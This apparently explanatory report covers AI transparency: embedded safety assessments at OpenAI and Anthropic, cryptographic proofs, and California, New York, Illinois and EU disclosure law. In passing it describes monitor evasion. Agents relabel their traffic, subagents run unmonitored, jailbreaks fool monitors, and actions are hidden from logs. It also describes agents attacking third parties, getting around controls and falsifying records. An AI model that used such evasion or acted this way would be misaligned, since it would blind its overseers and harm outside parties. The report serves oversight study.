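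For such requests, a developer can ask who the user is. OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity abilities "critical" under its own safety rules. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, while a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI said it would widen access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak. It has kept a similar arrangement for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose cyber functions require separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

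Suppose that, in the earlier example, verification cuts the share of defenders refused from 30% to 5%. Some attackers get through with stolen or borrowed identities, so the share of attackers refused also falls, from 90% to 80%. The model then refuses about 50 defenders and 8 attackers. This restriction reduces harm if an attacker would do more than about 6 times as much damage as a defender would prevent, compared with 33 times before. Verification can therefore be better than a general refusal even if it is easier to cheat.

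The defenders who still lack access may be those who most need help. A bank's security department can easily prove what it does, but a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no employer to vouch for her, and a small hospital may not know that it can apply. Z.ai raised the same objection to restricted access.

Delay also hurts defenders, because open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. He cites a lag of four to six months, so a defender who waits three weeks for verification loses 12% to 17% of that time.

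A developer can verify who a user is without knowing what the user's agents will do. AISI was about as trustworthy a user as Anthropic and OpenAI could have found, and its agents still attacked third parties. A developer that lifts safeguards for a verified hospital should also limit which systems the hospital's agents can reach, especially if the hospital plans to leave them running overnight.

### Weight security and outside research

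Keeping a model's weights on a few closely guarded machines makes them harder to steal, but it also keeps them from outside researchers who could find faults the developer missed or preferred to ignore. A researcher with an ordinary account can ask the hospital assistant for a dangerous dose, but she sees only whether it refuses. If it does, she cannot tell whether the model could produce the answer without its safeguards, so she may underestimate what an attacker who gets past them could obtain.

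Wider access improves research but gives an attacker more to gain by breaking into the researcher's systems:

| Access | What the researcher can study | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Answers and refusals, as any customer sees them | Almost nothing new |
| Account with safeguards switched off | What the model can do without its filters | Dangerous help, until the developer closes the account |
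| Internal readings from a model on the developer's machines | How the model represents a patient's age or a hidden instruction | Details of the design, and perhaps enough data to help copy parts of the model |
| A copy of the weights | Everything above, plus how the model changes with further training | The model itself, permanently |

The third level offers many of the benefits of the fourth without the permanent loss. Its main drawback is that the developer can see what the researcher is looking for and can withdraw access if it dislikes the results. Even limited extra access helps. AISI says Anthropic and OpenAI improved its evaluations by giving it non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

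In the incidents of 2026, AISI and Irregular both made mistakes that affected outsiders, so developers have a security reason to be careful about whom they trust with an unrestricted model. But the largest breach started in OpenAI's own test environment, so keeping research in-house does not remove the danger. It would be more consistent to require the same isolation and monitoring from everyone who tests a model without safeguards, including the developer's own staff.

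Governments also restrict access, partly for reasons other than fear of theft. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies not to share their newest models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official justified the request to Politico by saying that "they're American companies". Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 that month without letting AISI test it first. The loss of scrutiny was notable because AISI had found unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, an earlier model in the series, weeks before.

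Narayan later announced that Britain had regained pre-release access to models. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

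## Outside assessment as a substitute for full publication

Testers with early access to a model help the public only if they can report what they find. A developer that does not want to publish confidential material can show it to an outsider whom readers trust, and the outsider can publish a judgement. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a developer properly monitors its AI agents. The hospital needs someone competent to read the monitoring code, try to defeat it and report the result. The code itself would be of little use to the hospital, and publishing it would help attackers get around the monitors.

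The value of an outside assessor's judgement depends on what the assessor could see, who chose the questions, who controlled the text, and whether readers can tell that something is missing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why the choice of questions matters. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic, but the monitors that read reasoning text did not run on the cyber tests from which its agents attacked Hugging Face. An assessor hired only to check the overall percentage could have confirmed it and missed this gap.

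Assessors should declare redactions (passages removed before publication), as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose assessors examine 100 developers and find a serious fault at 20 of them. If developers can remove half of these findings without disclosing it, 90 reports will show no serious fault, but 10 of them (11%) will have had one removed. Now suppose assessors must declare redactions. The same ten findings are removed, and 30 of the 80 developers without a serious fault also remove passages, for legitimate reasons. Readers can then trust the 50 unredacted reports that show no serious fault, and know that a quarter of the 40 redacted ones omit one. If assessors may also state whether a redaction affected their conclusions, readers can identify those ten.

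### What assessors can find from inside

Outside testers have mostly used models through an interface much like the one customers use. In an embedded assessment, testers work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation GovAI, report that METR carried out the first such assessment at a leading AI developer in March 2026. For that assessment, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents.

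The system decided what to monitor partly by checking whether traffic came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An agent could change one setting to make its traffic appear to come from elsewhere, which would make the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR also found a bug that left subagents (helpers that an agent starts) unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. Basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors, even when METR warned them about the attack.

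An outsider with an ordinary account could not have found the wrong label or the subagent bug, because both were in the company's systems rather than in the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for some dangers. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as happened at Hugging Face.

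Embedded access can also be more secure than remote access. A remote assessor needs login details that work over the internet, and anyone who steals them may reach the model. An assessor in the developer's office can use a company laptop in a locked room. But assessors on site will overhear conversations and see screens that have nothing to do with their task, so the developer has less control over what they learn.

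### The options and their costs

Charnock and colleagues compare several ways to arrange an assessment. The table lists the options for four of the choices involved, from least to most demanding.

| Choice | Options | Problem with the lightest option | Problem with the most demanding option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Fixed period; until agreed questions are answered; continuous | Time may run out while questions remain open | It ties up staff, and assessors may become too close to the people they assess |
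| Timing | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | The developer may invite assessors only when it expects good results | Vetting, devices and supervision are hard to arrange at short notice |
| Publication | Nothing; a statement that the review took place; a summary; a detailed report | The public learns nothing and cannot press for repairs | There is more text to check for secrets, and developers may refuse to take part |
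| Escalation of serious findings | No procedure; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | Findings may never reach anyone with the power to act | Developers may be less willing to volunteer |

They recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work. The developer could redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The assessor would control the text and state whether any redaction matters to the conclusions. The developer would then publish its plan for acting on the recommendations.

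Continuous assessment has precedents in other industries. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every plant, and its bank regulator keeps staff on site at banks with assets above $500 billion. Those inspectors have legal powers, but an AI developer can end or decline to renew a voluntary arrangement, so an assessor who wants to be invited back has a reason to soften bad news. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors and imposing a waiting period before they can work for a company they assessed or one of its competitors. Some American bank examiners must wait a year before they can work for a bank they supervised. But few people are qualified to assess AI developers, so strict rules could leave too few assessors.

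Outside assessment also exposes developers to legal risk. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a report that a security consultant had written about a breach. An AI developer that lets an assessor document its failures may likewise create evidence for a future lawsuit, a risk that competitors avoid by refusing assessment. Charnock and colleagues would allow contracts to include procedures for responding to court orders. They also discuss a clause that would let the developer block publication of the findings, leaving only a notice of the assessment's purpose and dates. Such a clause might attract nervous developers, but readers would be wise to treat the notice as a bad sign.

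They judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but they had only two embedded assessments to draw on, and neither was continuous. METR's findings at Anthropic are good evidence that a short visit can reveal serious faults. The case for a permanent presence depends more on how quickly developers change their systems, since those changes can make a report out of date within months.

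### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, carried out the other assessment at OpenAI in July and August 2026, investigating the Hugging Face breach. Mother Jones reports that it involved two METR staff members and one researcher from another nonprofit. The researchers spent six days on site over three visits, rather than the two days OpenAI had planned. According to Reuters, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

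The researchers could not question the model involved or directly access data from the infrastructure. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, far too much for three people to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, which cost about $400,000. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

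The records were also flawed. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts they reviewed showed signs that agents had used tricks to make the recorded commands and results differ from what the agents had done. The report is more credible because it disclosed these limits. It is good evidence of what many agents did, but weak evidence that no agent did anything else.

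OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting assessors after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls. Declaring redactions does not reveal this kind of restraint, because it affects what assessors write in the first place.

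### The METR and Redwood pilot

One researcher each from METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. CNA reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises.

The outside assessors found several new vulnerabilities. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Another could have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. OpenAI told the assessors it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, so the public still has only OpenAI's word for them.

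OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose anything it redacted. If the summary mentions no serious fault in some part of the monitoring system, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers found none, found one but left it out, or had to remove it. The two organisations said they expected more transparency in future assessments.

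The pilot probably did more for safety and security than for transparency. OpenAI learned of weaknesses that its own staff had missed, without giving attackers a detailed account of them. Withholding the details was reasonable while the flaws remained unfixed, but it is harder to justify once OpenAI has fixed them, unless the details would help someone attack a similar system.

### The agreements of November 2026

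On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said the agreements would also support its commitments under the White House accord on AI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Transluce's staff can read the full reasoning text of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI pays for the computing power but does not pay Transluce or its staff.

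Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because outsiders have no other way to learn about those models, and models under internal testing attacked Hugging Face. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Transluce can also take disagreements. The committee can therefore act on unpublished findings, but the public will not know whether it should have acted.

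Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which Apollo will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

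Apollo's terms, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also restrict what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over facts that its staff know but haven't recorded.

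The table compares these terms with those of the two earlier assessments at OpenAI.

| | Hugging Face investigation | METR and Redwood pilot | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Six days over three visits | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Four months |
| People | Three researchers | Two researchers, accompanied on site | OpenAI approves each embedded staff member | Six researchers; OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, and Apollo can suggest names |
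| Who receives the findings | The public, in a detailed report | OpenAI, in 61 pages; the public, in a broad summary | The public, for released models; a board committee, in full | The public, in two reports |
| What OpenAI may redact | Any non-public information beyond the agreed scope and terms | Sensitive information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |
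| What assessors may say about redactions | The report explained their significance | They could not independently disclose them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

The November terms are better than those of the pilot in the last row. Transluce will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions. The forum's conditions for embedded assessors include control over their own text, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and no payment that depends on the result. If other assessors use the same standard, readers will be able to compare their independence without studying each contract.

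METR plans two assessments. The first will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The second assessment would test the monitors further, and METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on it.

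Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training. It plans to publish some of its findings, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz fairly compares this to contract work. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but a hospital should not count its work as independent scrutiny.

### The dispute over who controls the text

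In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its two anonymous sources said that the companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, one source said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

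Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while the two sides built a working relationship. This is a large exception because the developer can also decide which new firms become established partners, and a firm that publishes a harsh first report may not become one. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator under the new commitment, but had not settled how Faculty would report its findings.

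OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. The METR and Redwood pilot did not follow this practice, though its terms dated from the summer, before OpenAI's public commitments. The agreements with Transluce and Apollo matched OpenAI's description more closely.

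Control over which facts an assessor may publish can matter as much as control over wording. Reuters saw a contract under which evaluators could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. A person familiar with past dealings said that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risk. For example, an assessor might want to write that a monitor reads only a tenth of an agent's actions. That figure would show that the monitor is weak, but competitors could also learn from it how the company saves money, and attackers could learn how likely they are to escape notice.

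An earlier exercise handled this problem by letting companies limit disclosure without controlling the conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and decided which of it METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report without needing their approval. The report could therefore state METR's conclusions without always including the evidence for them, and Charnock and colleagues note that METR did not mark every place where supporting context had been removed.

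The companies' fear of leaks is understandable, since an assessor could later work for a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. These measures limit what information assessors can take with them, without requiring the company to control the text of a report. However, employees may say less to assessors when a colleague is in the room.

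### The promise of employee-like access

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable. Its statement is especially good evidence because Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in 2027 and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the restrictions.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Under that rule, an engineer is unlikely to tell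 Apollo that managers ignored a warning.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said that assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Even if so, an employee can follow a problem from a log to a colleague and then to another team without asking permission each time. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary agreements but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, is more critical and objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what assessors can investigate.

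OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR, which they deny. The researchers later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of employee-like access. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

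Whatever the three did or did not share, their dismissal could make assessments less informative. A company is entitled to protect confidential information, but embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over alleged contact with an assessor have a strong reason to say as little as possible. Charnock and colleagues want contracts to protect whistleblowing by assessors. Employees who speak to assessors need similar protection, or the right to interview them will be much less useful.

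### Proving a claim without revealing its basis

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust either the assessor or the developer, but only for narrow claims. The simplest method is a commitment, such as the hashes that Anthropic publishes before it releases its flaw reports. A safer version hashes the document *m* together with a long random number *r*:

*c* = *H*(*m*, *r*)

where *H* is the hash function. The developer publishes *c* at once, and *m* and *r* later.

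The random number *r* prevents guessing. Suppose an assessor commits to a verdict that is either "pass" or "fail". Without *r*, anyone could hash both words and see which result matches. If *r* is 128 bits long, they would have to try up to about 3.4 × 10^38 values for each word.

A developer can also commit to a whole archive with one hash. It hashes each log, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one hash remains. For 1,024 logs, that takes ten rounds. The developer can later prove that a particular log was in the archive by revealing that log and ten hashes, without disclosing the other logs. This lets an assessor spot-check the archive. If the developer altered 10 of 1,000 logs after publishing the final hash, an assessor who opened 100 at random would have about a 65% chance of catching at least one.

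The same method could show how much of a report a developer has redacted. An assessor could hash each paragraph separately and publish the combined hash and the number of paragraphs, if the contract allowed it. Readers of a public version could then count the missing paragraphs and check any that the developer later released.

A commitment cannot show that a record was complete or true in the first place. If OpenAI had committed to its transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, the record would still have been missing 10% and would still have included the agents' false entries.

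Secure hardware can prove that a particular test took place. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area designed to be unreadable even to the machine's owner. The processor uses a key built in by the manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it ran. A developer could load its secret weights into this area and an assessor its secret questions. Only the score would come out, so neither would see the other's secrets.

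Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind in *Attestable Audits* and ran standard tests on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. In *Confidential Computing on nVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu, Yin and colleagues ran models of 8 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) with and without this protection. It slowed the models by less than 7% for most typical requests.

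The signature is only as reliable as the hardware. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected processors using inexpensive equipment attached to a machine's memory. A developer usually owns the machine that runs its model, so it has the physical access that such an attack requires. An assessor could reduce this risk by using a machine in a neutral data centre. Even then, the signature would not show that customers receive the model the assessor tested.

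A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else, and without special hardware. Suppose you want to prove to a colour-blind friend that two otherwise identical balls have different colours, without telling him which is red. He hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be nearly certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

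For an AI model, the claim could be that weights matching a published commitment produced a particular answer to a particular question. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) combine proofs of such claims into a certificate that a model with secret weights reached a stated score on a public test.

These proofs require far more computation than secure hardware does. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports proving one complete run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, whereas a normal run takes seconds. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for the 264 requests in the MLCommons jailbreak test would take 66 hours on one machine. If proving time grew in proportion to model size, a single proof for a model with a trillion parameters would take about 19 hours. Such a delay might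 be acceptable for a few important results, but not for every answer a hospital receives.

A zero-knowledge proof also cannot show that the test was good. A developer could prove that its dosing assistant scored 99% on a set of questions even if none of them mentioned children. None of these methods could have led METR to the setting that hid agents from Anthropic's monitors, because they can check only claims that someone has already thought to make.

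## What the law requires developers to publish and allows them to withhold

Embedded assessors can work inside a developer only as long as the developer agrees, but a law can require unwilling companies to disclose information. California, New York and Illinois have all passed such laws since September 2025. Under all three, a developer must publish certain documents, may redact them for reasons listed in the law, and must send the state some further information in confidence. The state's attorney general can sue for a penalty if the developer doesn't comply.

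### The California report

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats transparency as a way to hold companies accountable and considers who could use each piece of information. It often favors publication over private reporting, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm.

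Bommasani and colleagues answer worries about security and trade secrets with an idea from economics, the Pareto frontier, where one goal can be improved only by making another worse. They "strongly believe" that AI companies have not reached it and so could disclose more with little or no harm to security or trade secrets. Developers could publish general information about risks, especially risks that other models have already shown. Before publishing a specific vulnerability, they could warn those who can fix it. They could also publish whatever their competitors already know, and give more sensitive commercial information to the government if it can keep that information safe.

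The 2025 transparency index supports this argument, since companies that make similar products disclosed very different amounts. But the argument doesn't settle cases where the same information is useful to both the public and attackers, such as the share of AI agents' actions that a developer's monitors read. The goals conflict in these cases, and a law has to determine who decides whether to publish.

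### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, contains the full text. The law covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish two kinds of document:

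- A framework describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of models it uses internally.
- A transparency report accompanies each new frontier model and summarises the developer's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as this report.

Senator Wiener's office described his bill, SB 53, as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law. Companies had not always kept to the spirit of those commitments. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* reported in 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and that OpenAI had published no system card for GPT-4.1. SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish the report by the time they release the model. However,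 the law does not prescribe particular tests, so developers summarise whatever assessments they carried out under their own frameworks.

A hospital would learn almost nothing about wrong doses from these documents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping human control. An assistant that gives adult doses to children in many hospitals, one child at a time, falls outside this definition. The hospital would at least learn the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, which even smaller frontier developers must publish.

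A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. The penalty gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague promises. A developer that promises to test for cyber risks "where appropriate" can hardly break that promise. Developers can also weaken an earlier promise if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

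### Who can check a redaction

SB 53 lets developers remove passages only when necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information removed and explain why, as far as the need for secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Readers therefore know when something has been removed, whereas readers of the public summary of METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI could not be sure.

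Checking whether the stated reason for a redaction is true is much harder. Suppose a developer's monitors read few of its agents' actions, and the developer redacts that figure, citing cybersecurity. The reason may be sincere, but the redaction still hides a weak safeguard. SB 53 does not give the state a routine right to read the unredacted original. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need some reason to sue. Keeping originals for five years is therefore most useful to investigators after an accident. The trade-secret ground for redaction is also too broad, because it has no exception for secrets the public needs to judge a danger.

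Employees could expose an improper redaction. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against staff responsible for managing serious risks for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who manage the employee or can investigate the problem. It does not cover reports to outside assessors such as METR, although they may be best able to understand the problem. An employee who told METR what a redaction concealed would need protection from another law.

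### The European approach

The European Union relies more on having developers give different information to different readers. Bommasani and colleagues explain that its AI Act requires developers to tell the public about their training data and copyright policies. Developers must send further information, including how they reduce risks, to the EU, national governments and companies that build products on their models. A code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can comply, with separate chapters on transparency and on safety and security.

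*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes the code as requiring private reports to regulators as well as public frameworks. The reports on each model must describe how the developer has used and expects to use the model, including to build or test other models.

Under this approach, the company that built the hospital's assistant on another developer's model would receive information that the hospital might not. A regulator can also assess a safeguard whose details would help attackers if made public. But the public never sees the report, so people can't ask about specific omissions as they can when they see a redaction in a Californian framework.

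The AI Act also exempts open-weight models from its transparency duties unless they pose systemic risks. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the exemption partly to the transparency of open models. But open weights do not show what the developer found in testing, and several companies that release them scored poorly on the transparency index.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The March 2026 amendments brought the act close to SB 53, and the two laws' redaction clauses are now almost identical.

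The bill that the New York State Senate published in 2025 would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol on request. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, removed this useful check. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version also omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

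New York's version is still stronger than California's in two respects. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which leaves less room for vague promises, although Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' required frameworks identical. New York's new oversight office can also add reporting and publication requirements. The act mentions sending frameworks to the office as one possible requirement, so the office might be able to obtain unredacted copies.

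Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when it passed SB 315 in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, but the developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

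The outside auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's disclosure rules, including the limits on redaction. From 2028, the auditor will therefore be able to compare the original framework with the published one and object to unjustified redactions. But the developer may redact the auditor's report before publishing it, and the state receives the redacted version too. If the auditor writes that a redaction hides a weak monitor, the developer could try to remove that sentence on cybersecurity grounds.

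The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, but a compliance audit doesn't test whether a model is safe, so a developer that promises little in its framework can pass and still release a dangerous model. The table compares the three laws, and its information on the Illinois penalties comes from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

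| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Enacted 29 September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Outsiders with a routine right to unredacted documents | None | None, though the oversight office can add reporting rules | The auditor |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
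| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

### Reporting incidents

All three states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, and they define these in the same way:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
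- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

This definition is too narrow for security, because under these rules a developer does not have to report the theft of a model's weights until it has led to an injury or a catastrophe. The definition may also exclude the most serious incidents of 2026. The Hugging Face breach caused no known deaths or injuries, so it would count only if OpenAI's agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes. The agents did get around its controls, and some transcripts showed signs of falsified records, but OpenAI could dispute whether this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents in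 AISI's July tests tried to deceive a stranger rather than their model's developer, so their actions would probably not count.

The reporting deadlines start when a developer learns of an incident, which can be well after it happens. OpenAI accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, knew about it in August, and notified the government on 10 September. The American state laws do not require notice to Australia, and access to a portal would not by itself be a critical safety incident. If their deadlines had applied, the notice would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August. It would have missed a 72-hour limit even if OpenAI had learned of the access on 31 August.

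A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped during the weeks before OpenAI knew about the incident. A developer with poor monitoring discovers incidents late and can lawfully report them late, so reporting rules work well only if developers must also monitor their systems.

The public will see little of what developers report. California exempts the reports from its public records law because they could contain information that threatens public safety or hinders the response to an incident. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must publish information from the reports each year in anonymous, combined form. Since few companies develop frontier models, officials may have to leave out much of it to keep readers from guessing which company was involved.

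Bommasani and colleagues had recommended a broader system for learning from harm. They cite American aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the aviation regulator, and they suggest sharing summaries of common problems with industry and the public. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical incidents, but it requires the state to review only the reports from developers. Its reporting system was also designed for a different kind of event than a tenfold overdose reported by a nurse.

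### Models that work inside the company

A developer can use a model internally for months before it publishes a transparency report, because the duty to publish begins when outsiders can use the model. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a developer should disclose about internal use.

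Their proposal covers models that do "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. A misaligned or compromised model could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. The proposal also covers models available to customers, because these can do the same damage when the developer uses them on its own systems.

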